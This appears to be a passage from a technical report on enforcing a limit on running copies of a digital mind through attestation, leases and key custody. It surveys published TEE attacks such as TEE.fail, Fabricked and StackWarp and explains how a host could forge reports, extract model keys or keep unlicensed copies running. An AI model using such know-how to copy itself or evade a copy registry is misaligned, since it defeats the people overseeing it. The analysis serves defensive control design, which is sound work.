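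The operator could still combine two conversations by placing Anna's and Ben's messages in a single transcript, labeling them with their names and having the model answer each in a different character. This would use one cache and one slot. Whether it breaks the rule again depends on what counts as an instance. The operator has started only one mind if a mind is one model in one conversation, but may have started two if minds are counted by character.

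Counting characters would require looking inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers prompted three models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. In one of the models, four directions of variation accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. An attested monitor might one day detect such patterns. But Beckmann and Butlin still treat the idea that characters occupy separate regions with natural boundaries as a hypothesis, and without those boundaries a monitor could not produce a definite count.

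### Certificates for what a chip holds

Proposals for verifying international agreements would also collect evidence from the AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into checking the computing work a state declares and establishing that there is no undeclared work. In the verification layer built into the chips, secure boot and confidential computing would ensure that each chip logs traces of its activity. Trusted system software with access to the chip's memory and programs would verify which code the chip ran and where the model and data were in its memory.

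For digital minds, a certificate for the Oslo server might state that each GPU holds 17.5 gigabytes of F's weights, with their hash, and 26 gigabytes of conversation caches. It would also have to account for the remaining 36 gigabytes on each GPU. Across eight GPUs, that free space could hold 88 more conversations of 10,000 tokens or a second copy of the weights. If the certificate listed only the declared data, an operator could hide either one there.

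Finding the model in memory is difficult if the operator disguises it, and the proposal lists this as an open research problem. One simple disguise is to reorder the units in a layer of the neural network. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes the file's hash but not what the network computes. Even a layer with only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. An operator could register F and a reordered F as two different minds, with ten slots each. The verifier could put the units into a standard order before hashing, but an operator has other ways to rewrite a network without changing its behaviour, such as doubling the weights going into some units and halving those coming out.

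Measurements outside the chips could provide a separate check. The proposal describes devices that record the data passing between AI chips, and sensors that measure their power use. If the Oslo server divides the model by layers, each conversation sends 8,192 numbers from one GPU to the next at each step. A batch of 64 sends about a megabyte and a batch of ten about 0.16 megabytes, so a recording device could distinguish them without access to the conversations. The check would have to account for times when the server is processing a new opening, which sends far more data.

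The proposal covers large projects that use thousands of chips for months, and deliberately excludes smaller activities. Its summary says that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested, and that some existing chips may need replacing. A cap on copies would have to apply to individual servers with eight GPUs, and there would be many more of these to inspect than large projects.

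## How often the hardware has been broken

Every procedure for certifying, counting or moving copies of F assumes that the processor keeps its signing key secret and that outsiders can neither read nor change protected memory. Researchers have repeatedly shown that these assumptions can fail on Intel and AMD chips. They were studying cloud security, but a host who wanted an unlicensed copy of F could use the same flaws.

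### The record since 2018

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 for home computers, mainly for copy protection, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to read the memory of SGX enclaves from outside. Plundervolt, ZombieLoad and RIDL followed in 2019, ÆPIC Leak in 2022 and Downfall in 2023. SGX.Fail, also from 2022, found that vulnerable machines kept their "trusted" status for months after the flaws were published, so a verifier relying on that status would have kept accepting them. In March 2026, a researcher named Ermolov extracted one of SGX's root keys from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel cannot replace that key with an update because it is fixed in the hardware.

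The table lists Foreshadow and the attacks since 2023 that matter most for a cap on copies. Shen and Qin present one of these attacks and survey most of the others on AMD chips. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory, and Zen 1 to Zen 5 are generations of AMD processors.

| Date | Attack | Chips affected | Access needed | What the attacker gained | The maker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
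| 2018 | Foreshadow | Intel SGX | Host software | Contents of enclave memory | Updates |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | Ability to undo a virtual machine's recent changes to memory | Updates |
| 2024 | BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Usually physical, $10 of equipment | Access to protected memory | Partial fixes |
| Early 2025 | EntrySign | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | Ability to load unauthorised microcode | Updates |
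| Autumn 2025 | Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical, $50 | Ability to corrupt or replay protected memory, and to read it on SGX | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
| Autumn 2025 | WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical, under $1,000 | Key that signs SGX reports | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical, under $1,000 | Intel's signing key, and keys in use inside AMD virtual machines | Both: physical attacks are out of scope |
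| January 2026 | StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP, all Zen generations | Host software | Control over what protected programs do | Updates |
| April 2026 | Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Host software | Access to protected memory, forged reports | Updates |
| May 2026 | BreakFAST | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Host software | Forged reports, debugging switched on | Accepted as in scope, updates |
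| 2026 | Root-seed extraction | AMD EPYC Milan (Zen 3) | Host software and firmware | Secret behind all of a chip's signing keys | AMD: no action necessary |
| June 2026 | Staleus | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Host software | Access to protected memory | Accepted as in scope, updates |

Eight of the twelve attacks needed only control of the host's software, which is the threat that TEEs exist to withstand.

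### What a break does to a cap

Suppose the cap is 100 and the Oslo server runs one of the copies. If the server's host finds a way to read protected memory, the host can take F, or the key that decrypts F, and run copies outside the scheme. Fabricked and Staleus gave this kind of access, as did Battering RAM on SGX.

An attacker who can alter memory can make the count of running copies wrong. If the attacker controls the registry's own server and restores a page of its memory from when 99 copies were running, the registry will admit one copy too many. An attacker who controls only the Oslo server might change the loader's record of when its lease ends, so that the copy keeps running after the registry has given its slot to another. The registry can correct its own list once the error is found, but it cannot stop a copy whose loader doesn't enforce the lease.

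A stolen signing key lets an ordinary computer pass as a certified one. The host writes the measurement the registry expects, signs it and receives the key for F. The registry cannot detect the forgery, because the signature is valid. The host could pose as any number of certified machines until someone revoked the stolen key, though it needs only one forged report to decrypt F.

An attack can have more than one of these effects. BreakFAST and Staleus, for example, altered a virtual machine's settings to switch on debugging, which let the attacker read its memory.

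### Devices on the memory bus

A server's memory is on removable modules outside the processor. A TEE encrypts data before sending it there, so someone who taps the memory bus, the connection between the two, sees the data only as ciphertext. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could still see which addresses an enclave used. Equipment for this kind of attack was thought to cost about $170,000, so cloud customers could reasonably assume that few people would try it.

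The attacks of autumn 2025 were far cheaper. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM device cost its inventors $50. Its predecessor, BadRAM, made a memory module report a false size when the machine started, which a start-up check can catch. The new device behaves normally at start-up, then "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", according to researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). An attacker can use it to give a protected program old or false data. Intel acknowledges that on SGX the attacker can also read and write protected memory at will.

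WireTap only observes the bus. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, it extracts the key that signs SGX's attestation reports, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000. The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a block of memory holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read that block from then on without the encryption key.

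An observer probably could not read F's weights this way, because the processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time and sixteen one-byte weights have far too many possible combinations to list. Cryptographic keys are an easier target because programs often handle them in small pieces with few possible values, and the host needs only the key for F.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extended the attack to servers with DDR5 memory, which the newest Intel and AMD processors use. Their set-up also cost under $1,000, and they say hobbyists could build it. They extracted the signing key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to fully patched platforms. With the key, they could forge reports for SGX or TDX software that ran without any protection, and a registry that accepted only patched machines would have accepted those reports.

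The forged reports also undermined attestation for GPUs, which depends on attested code running on the main processor. If the host forges the main processor's report, that code may never have run. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs, and ran AI workloads that passed attestation but were unprotected. In a scheme for digital minds, one stolen key could be enough to fake the registry's evidence about both the Oslo server and the eight GPUs.

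Chuang and colleagues also tested other systems in use. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, handles millions of dollars a month in TDX virtual machines. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without detection. The Secret Network keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that maintain its ledger. The researchers extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to get the master key, which exposed the whole network. A cap on copies of F would have the same weakness if all hundred servers used the same key for F, because the file would then be only as safe as the least secure server.

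TEE.fail affected AMD less than Intel. Unmitigated Risk says the attack extracted attestation keys from both companies' hardware, but Chuang and colleagues describe extracting only Intel's. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted keys that an ordinary program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, even with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature AMD added to stop the host's software from observing encrypted memory. That could still defeat a cap on copies, because the loader's private key would be this kind of key.

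### Attacks from the host's software

The 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP in the table needed no access to the inside of the server. StackWarp depends on simultaneous multithreading, a common feature that lets two threads share one processor core. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host on one thread could change the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine on the other. A program uses the stack pointer to find its working data and to know where to continue after each subroutine. The researchers used this to recover a private key, log in to a server without its password and gain administrator rights in two ways. A host with this much control might be able to make a loader skip its lease check, although nobody has tested this.

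Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus exploit Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between the cores, the memory and the AMD Secure Processor, which is SEV-SNP's root of trust. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) note in *Fabricked* that SEV-SNP's threat model doesn't trust the motherboard maker or the cloud provider to configure this network correctly. AMD still lets the motherboard's firmware configure much of it, and relies on the secure processor to check the result. The three attacks got around this protection in different ways.

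The Fabricked attack gave a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's summary in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes also covers Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers.

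In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) tricked the secure processor into changing protected settings on the host's behalf. They forged reports and switched on debugging in a virtual machine that had started without it, and say both attacks worked every time. As with the flaw in TDX migration, checking the debugging flag at launch would not have helped. AMD accepted that the flaw was within its threat model, and AMD (2026) scored the more serious of its two entries 8.5 out of 10.

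*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which the secure processor works with out-of-date data from memory while the cores have newer data in their caches. The researchers used this to switch on debugging and to read and write the memory of a fully attested virtual machine, and again report 100% success. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD rated the flaw as medium, at 4.0 out of 10, and said that an attack depends on precise timing. AMD's score covers only the risk that someone could alter data, not that they could read it. This matters for a cap on copies because reading memory would give the host F. The researchers' demonstration of debugging mode seems to support their more serious assessment.

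The fifth attack defeats AMD's versioned signing keys. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed that all of these keys come from, using an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor. The host must control the server's firmware and install an old version with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. With the seed, the host can sign reports as any version, so a later update would not help.

Shen and Qin reported the extraction to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on an earlier attack that used an already disclosed flaw. This answer seems weak when the host is the suspect. According to Shen and Qin, the flawed code is in the chip's permanent memory and does not prevent a return to old firmware, so a dishonest host can always reinstall it. A registry would do better to refuse all reports from Milan processors.

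A host can sometimes interfere with protected software without breaking the chip's signature or encryption. In the BadAML attack, described in Shen and Qin's survey, a host inserts code into a virtual machine's kernel through start-up tables that the launch measurement does not cover. The attestation report is still genuine and has the expected measurement, but the kernel is running the host's code.

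### Physical attacks and the makers' threat model

In its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel repeated its position on WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel gave those two attacks no CVE number, the identifier for an acknowledged flaw, on the grounds that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when an attacker has physical access.

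The companies had described these limits before the attacks. Intel published its position in 2021, and AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. Intel also had a practical reason for using weaker memory encryption in its newer server design. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older SGX for home computers had stronger encryption but could protect at most 512 megabytes, while the server design supports a terabyte. A one-terabyte mind would be about 2,000 times the older design's limit.

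Cloud companies can also provide some of the protection that the chip lacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. According to the post, a random attacker could not get in, but someone who did would need only an estimated 15 minutes and $1,000 of equipment to carry out TEE.fail.

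Critics object that many customers buy this technology so that they don't have to trust the company running the machine. In Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), security researcher HD Moore said he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects that let anyone join from anywhere by showing a trusted attestation status, even though the chip makers assumed that the machines were in guarded buildings.

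Whether the makers' assumption holds for a cap depends on who wants the extra copy. Suppose an AI company licensed for 100 copies of F rents servers from an independent cloud provider. Its employees don't control the building, so they would need to bribe a technician to attach a device to the memory bus. If the company runs F in its own data centre, however, the guards work for the party the cap is meant to restrain. A person running a licensed mind on a server in a basement can also open the case at any time. In the last two cases, the threat model excludes the most likely offender.

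The earliest version of SGX had a threat model closer to what a limit on copies needs. A film company using it for copy protection had to assume that the attacker owned the computer. Intel later adapted the technology for the cloud, where it could rely on the cloud provider to guard the machines. The older chips still wouldn't work, because Foreshadow and its successors broke them with software alone and their protected memory was far too small.

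A maker can also change which attacks it defends against. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described an attack that might let someone with physical access run their own code on the secure processor. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but still released fixes as an additional layer of defence.

### What the counter-measures would have stopped

Firmware updates would have stopped most of the software attacks if hosts had installed them in time. One AMD firmware release for Zen 5 servers, Turin PI 1.0.0.8, fixed Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus. AMD sent it to equipment makers on 26 November 2025, two months after learning of BreakFAST and more than four months before any of the three attacks became public. Equipment makers still had to pass the update on, and a host who wanted to run an extra copy would have a reason not to install it.

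The registry therefore has to raise its minimum firmware version after each fix. For Fabricked, AMD published minimum version numbers that a verifier can require, such as 28 for the SEV firmware on its Zen 4 servers. AMD's advisory for BreakFAST also had such numbers until 24 September 2026, when AMD removed them without giving a reason. Without them, a verifier may not be able to tell from a report whether the host has installed the BreakFAST fix. SEV-SNP's reports show whether simultaneous multithreading is on, so for StackWarp a registry could instead refuse servers that have it on. *BreakFAST* calls its own individual fixes a stop-gap and recommends stronger measures, because the underlying weaknesses could lead to further attacks.

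Updates cannot fix the memory encryption that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the encryption engine in current processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Newer Intel server processors have an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses, but Intel does not claim that it stops a device that only observes memory traffic.

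Revocation stops a stolen key from being accepted once someone knows about the theft. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, and a registry can keep its own list of chips it refuses. But a host that extracts a key from its own chip has no reason to tell anyone. If the host forges one report on Monday and the registry revokes the key on Friday, the host has had F since Monday. Revocation would still stop the host from using that key to get other minds' files or newer versions of F.

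Revoking a whole processor generation would be more effective against the Milan attack, but it would also stop minds on honest hosts. If honest hosts were running 30 of the 100 copies of F on Milan servers, refusing those machines at once would stop all 30. The registry could give hosts two weeks to move them, but a dishonest host could use that time to forge a report. The registry might reduce this risk by stopping new starts on Milan immediately while renewing leases for the minds already there.

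Proof of location would have stopped someone from using TEE.fail in a private building. Attestation reports identify a processor and its software, but not the processor's location. After the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began checking that servers were in recognised data centres or accepting only listed chips. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that requires evidence from both the chip maker and the data-centre operator. It also reports that Intel has announced a Platform Ownership Endorsement feature to address physical attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having an outside party certify the location and adding sensors that detect physical access to the machines, as Apple does.

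None of this would have stopped the software attacks on SEV-SNP, because a host can carry them out remotely. A list of approved chips is not enough if someone steals a chip's key before the chip enters the guarded building, because a forged report can give the listed chip's identifier. A cap on copies would also require the organisation that certifies the building to be independent of the host. Extra checks can prevent impersonation while leaving secrets exposed. Meta said that WhatsApp's protections would block TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's hardware. Under a cap, those secrets would include the key for F.

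A tamper-responding enclosure would also protect against the building's owner. IBM's 4758, a small security computer from the late 1990s, erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), argued that protecting a whole system from physical attack requires this kind of mechanism. An enclosure around the processor and its memory could have stopped Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, but it would not have stopped StackWarp or Fabricked.

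An enclosure that erases its keys when opened would be difficult to build around a server with eight GPUs, because the machine produces a great deal of heat and technicians have to replace failed parts. Each repair would erase the keys, so the mind would have to move or save its state first. A tamper-evident seal would be cheaper, since it only leaves a visible mark when someone opens the case. An inspector could then find out that the host had broken the rules, and the authorities could punish it, but F might already be on another computer.

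### What a tally can show

The table gives a minimum count of known failures. Published attacks have broken SEV-SNP on every processor generation from Zen 3 to Zen 5. Some worked on fully updated machines, and in some the host needed no special equipment. Attestation by itself therefore does not guarantee a cap on the number of copies.

The table is less useful for estimating how often the hardware fails. Eight of its twelve entries date from autumn 2025 or later, but it covers earlier years selectively, so it doesn't show that attacks are becoming more frequent. The number of entries also depends on how researchers divide their work. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* treats Fabricked and BreakFAST as members of one family, to which Staleus also belongs. The same research group at ETH Zurich found all three, and one AMD firmware release fixed them on Zen 5, so they could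 reasonably be counted as one failure or three.

A manufacturer can also have few entries because fewer people have studied its chips. All five attacks listed for 2026 were on AMD hardware, but this does not show that Intel's is safer. Giersfeld and colleagues say that researchers have not fully studied whether Intel and Arm chips have weaknesses like the one behind BreakFAST. A joint review by Google and Intel found five vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX, and De Meulemeester and colleagues used their memory device to forge TDX reports in 2026.

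Audits find flaws that never become named attacks. In February, AMD (2026) published a bulletin on vulnerabilities that its own staff and outside auditors found. One, in a debugging interface on the chip, scored 8.7 for severity, slightly higher than the main BreakFAST flaw. A named attack with its own website usually gets more attention than a bulletin entry, even if the entry describes a worse flaw.

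The table lists only attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Researchers usually warn the manufacturer and publish their findings, whereas a host who copied a mind would want to keep the flaw secret. The absence of publicly known thefts would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened.

The risk also builds up over time, because F must stay secret for as long as the cap is in force. If there were a 1% chance each year that some host would extract F, the chance of it staying secret for thirty years would be 0.99^30, or about 74%. With a yearly chance of 5%, it would be about 21%. The published attacks are not enough to determine which yearly rate is closer, because that also depends on how many hosts want an extra copy and how closely they are watched.

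## Who holds the keys

A dishonest host is not the only party that could defeat a cap on copies of F. The chip maker, the licensing authority and the trust company could each let an extra copy run, sometimes without going near a server. Between them they have four powers:

- certifying that a chip is genuine;
- deciding which software counts as approved;
- releasing the key that decrypts a mind file;
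- revoking any of these decisions.

| Power | Intel processors | AMD processors | NVIDIA GPUs | Under a cap on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying chips | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA | The same makers |
| Approving software | Intel for its own enclaves, the customer for the rest | AMD for firmware, the customer for the virtual machine | NVIDIA for firmware, the customer for the model | Makers for firmware, the licensing authority for the loader |
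| Releasing a key | The customer | The customer | The customer, or a key broker | The trust company, acting as registry |
| Revoking | Intel for certificates and old patch levels | AMD for certificates | NVIDIA for certificates | Makers, registry and licensing authority |

The powers overlap more than the table shows. A maker that can certify a false chip could also obtain F, because the trust company sends the key to any machine that appears genuine and runs the approved loader.

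### What the chip makers could do alone

Intel's reports depend on a root certificate that the company signed itself, which expires at the end of 2049 (Intel, 2020). Under this root, Intel certifies a key in each SGX machine and lets only enclaves it has signed use that key. One of these enclaves uses it to vouch for the key that signs quotes.

This rule stops a host from writing an enclave that vouches for a key of the host's choosing, but Intel could sign such an enclave itself. It could also certify a key that had never been inside a processor. Anyone with the falsely certified key could forge reports, just as they could with a stolen one. There is no public evidence that Intel has done either.

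AMD has a separate root key for each product line, valid for 25 years. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), its key distribution service creates a chip's certificate on request and does not store it. Customers can even request certificates for firmware versions that AMD hasn't released yet. A Milan chip has about four million possible combinations of version numbers for the boot loader, SEV firmware and microcode alone, each with its own signing key. AMD could hardly certify any of them on request unless it kept a secret for each chip from which it could work out the keys. AMD does not state in the specification that it keeps these secrets, but if it does, it could sign a report as any chip it has sold.

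AMD's alternative signing key hides which chip a cloud customer is using. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud provider and product line, so all of a provider's Milan servers on the same firmware can sign with the same key. According to enclaive's vendor documentation, *AMD SEV PKI*, AMD's service holds this seed, and a sealing key tied to it lets a workload move between the provider's machines. If a loader sealed the key for F this way, the provider could clone F on any of those servers. A sealing key tied to one chip would limit cloning to that chip.

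A chipmaker can certify a chip without knowing its private key. In an older Intel scheme for SGX, each machine generated its own private key through a procedure that, according to Intel, hid the key from the company. Intel certified one public key for a group of machines, so a signature showed that it came from a member of the group, but not which one. In the mode that gave customers the most privacy, a registry could not have told whether two reports came from the same machine. Intel also offered linkable signatures, which did reveal this. Neither mode would have stopped Intel from adding a false member to the group.

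Outsiders would find it hard to notice false certificates. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that AMD's service has no function that lists chips, so a caller must already know a chip's identifier to get its certificate. The registry therefore cannot compare the number of chips AMD has certified with the number it has sold.

Makers can also stop copies openly. Intel runs a service that publishes lists of revoked certificates and data on which patch levels are current. If 40 of the 100 copies of F ran on Intel machines in one country and Intel revoked those machines' certificates, a registry that automatically followed Intel's lists would stop renewing the 40 leases. With ten-minute leases, all 40 copies would stop within ten minutes. NVIDIA would have even more direct control if the registry relied on NVIDIA's online service to check GPU reports, because NVIDIA would then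 answer yes or no each time a copy asked to start.

All three companies are American, so one government could send orders to all of them. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. An order to certify a false chip would similarly require a company to misuse its own signature. Companies revoke certificates routinely, so an order to do that would be easier to carry out. It would also be easier to notice, because copies would stop, whereas a false certificate would leave no visible trace.

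### Outside checks on the makers

With an independent verifier, the maker need not take part in individual decisions. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes how third parties can check SGX machines in their own data centres, using certificates, revocation lists and patch data from Intel. The trust company could hire three such verifiers and require two of them to agree. The cap would then hold if a host bribed one verifier, but all three would still accept a false certificate from Intel.

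Open-source roots of trust make hardware easier to inspect because anyone can search the published design for flaws or back doors. OpenTitan, a project that Google started, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began together, publish designs for the small security processor that checks a chip's firmware and holds its keys. Inspecting a design doesn't show that the factory built it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scanned chip with its design code as an unsolved problem. Someone would still have to certify each finished chip's key.

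A public log of approved software guards against abuse by the licensing authority. Suppose the authority publishes one loader for F and secretly approves another that starts F twice. If the trust company accepts only measurements in the log, it will refuse the second loader unless the authority logs its measurement, where others can see it and ask for the code. Apple keeps a log of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices.

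A log of measurements can be a hash tree that only grows, like REBOUND's audit log. With a million entries, a proof that one measurement is in the log takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the operator shows different logs to different people, those people can detect it by comparing top hashes. A log of chip certificates could work the same way and make false certificates easier to find, but AMD and Intel would have to agree to publish every certificate they issue.

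### Splitting the release key

The trust company could start a 101st copy, or a thief could steal its key. Threshold custody addresses both problems by dividing the key among n holders so that any t of them, but no fewer, can use it together. In a good scheme, the holders never assemble the whole key, even when they use it.

The toy RSA key shows how. Its private key was 7, and its signature on the number 4 was 16, the remainder of 4⁷ after division by 33. Now split 7 into 1, 2 and 4. Anna gets the pieces 1 and 2, Ben gets 2 and 4, and Clara gets 1 and 4. Any two of them have all three pieces, but nobody has all three alone. To sign the number 4, Anna and Ben calculate:

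- Anna: 4¹ = 4, and 4² = 16;
- Ben: 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 25 after division by 33.

Whoever receives these results multiplies them to get 4 × 16 × 25 = 1,600, then divides by 33. The remainder is 16, the same signature as before, and neither Anna nor Ben has learned the piece they were missing. Anna could guess hers with numbers this small, but real pieces have hundreds of digits. For a rule of five out of nine, this method needs 126 pieces, and each holder keeps 70. Practical schemes use polynomials instead, so that each holder keeps a single number.

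RSA decryption uses the same calculation, so holders can also release F's key this way. The licensing authority encrypts F's key with the group's public key, and the Oslo loader sends its attestation report to all nine holders. Each holder checks the report, applies its pieces to the encrypted key and sends the result to the loader, encrypted so that only the loader can read it. The loader combines five of these results in protected memory, so none of the holders sees F's key.

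Suppose an attacker has compromised each holder with an independent probability of 5%. The chance that at least five of the nine have fallen is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from nine. The term for k = 5 is 126 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^4, or about 0.000032, and the others add very little. The total is about 3 in 100,000, compared with 5% for a single holder.

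In return, five holders must be reachable before any copy can start. If each holder is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others, no new copy can start for about 17 minutes a year. If the holders must also approve lease renewals, an outage that outlasts the leases would stop every running copy.

Even if the key is protected, too many copies can run. Suppose 99 of the 100 allowed copies are running, and hosts in Lyon and Bergen both ask for the last slot. Approval takes five of the nine holders, so any two approving groups have at least one holder in common. An honest holder in both groups would refuse the later request, but a corrupt one can approve both. Four honest holders then join it in approving Lyon, the other four join it in approving Bergen, and 101 copies run. If the hosts kept the two groups of honest holders separate from the beginning, each group could approve 100 copies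 with the corrupt holder's help, for a total of 200. The chance that at least one of the nine holders is corrupt is 37%.

In general, any two groups of t holders out of n share at least 2t − n members, so a count can withstand up to 2t − n − 1 corrupt holders. The table applies this to nine holders, with the same 5% chances as before.

| Holders needed | Chance that corrupt holders can release the key | Time per year with too few reachable | Corrupt holders the count withstands |
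|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 in 100,000 | 17 minutes | 0 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 hours | 2 |
| 7 | 3 in 100 million | 3 days | 4 |
| 9 | 2 in a trillion | 135 days | 8 |

The holders could keep the threshold at five if they agreed on a shared list before answering any request, much as the storage servers in ReplicaTEE do. Otherwise, requiring seven of the nine holders looks better for enforcing a cap than requiring five, as long as the mind can tolerate three days a year when nobody can start a copy.

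All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. If all nine keep their pieces on the same model of processor, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that opens all of them, the chance of losing the key under the five-of-nine rule rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 1%, roughly 300 times as much. If the holders instead use three different processors, three holders to each, with an independent 1% chance of a flaw in each design, the chance is about 0.13%. That is still about 40 times the original figure, because a single flaw gives the attacker three holders, leaving only two more to compromise among the other six. The 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP, which affected whole generations of AMD processors, suggest that shared flaws are a realistic worry.

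Holders can fail together for other reasons. If five of them are in one country, a single government could compel all five, so no country should have more than four. Holders might also share software or a security contractor. Even if all nine were honest, they would release F's key to an ordinary computer if they received a report signed with a stolen or falsely certified chip key. Splitting the release key does not divide the power to certify chips.

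An attacker could also steal the pieces gradually, and at one every two years would have five within a decade. Holders can prevent this by regularly replacing the pieces with new ones that add up to the same key. In the toy example, they could replace 1, 2 and 4 with 3, −1 and 5, which also add up to 7. Old pieces don't combine with new ones, so if the holders did this monthly and destroyed the old pieces, an attacker would have to steal five within the same month.

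### Chips that rival states would both trust

If a cap applied across borders, each state would have to rely on chips that a rival might secretly control. Researchers have studied this problem for treaties on AI training and deployment, but not for digital minds.

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) is a widely discussed proposal. Ansari describes it as placing a second chip, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system erases its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor so that the public can inspect its checking logic. Under a cap on copies, a processor like this could enforce leases without relying on the loader.

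FlexHEG also includes time-limited operating licences, which someone would have to sign. Its designers suggest requiring approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen set of governments. This is threshold custody with governments as the key holders. The calculation for nine holders would apply only if the governments acted independently, which allies might not do. Ansari rates such control by several parties as speculative, the lowest of his four levels of readiness. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one didn't reply.

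Another proposal spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which needs a signed licence to keep working. The public keys that check the licences are part of the chip's permanent memory, so nobody could replace them if someone stole the matching private key. The research organisation RAND describes a scheme in which a GPU with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed, so a mind on it would take a hundred days to experience what it normally would in one.

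Control over licences would also be a political problem. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects nuclear facilities with states' consent and cannot switch off their reactors remotely. A licensing body could switch off chips in another country by refusing to renew their licences. FlexHEG's designers think fully automatic checking on the chip is unlikely to work, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty. Gomes also wants an institution similar to the IAEA, and reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Most other states would have little hardware of their own to bargain with.

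*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checking, partly because a state may not trust the supplier of the first layer, security features built into chips. Two more layers use external devices that both sides have examined and could attach to existing chips. The analysis could run on small computing clusters that both sides guard. The last three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Under a cap, people could report a hidden copy that no certified chip had recorded. But these methods work less well when few people know the secret, and a single employee might be able to run one extra copy. The paper also recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action.

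Scher and Thiergart (2024) think, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari's sources estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. The two estimates are compatible, because adding a device to existing chips avoids the wait for new ones. But FlexHEG's designers say that high physical security could take several years, and that early versions may have to compromise on it.

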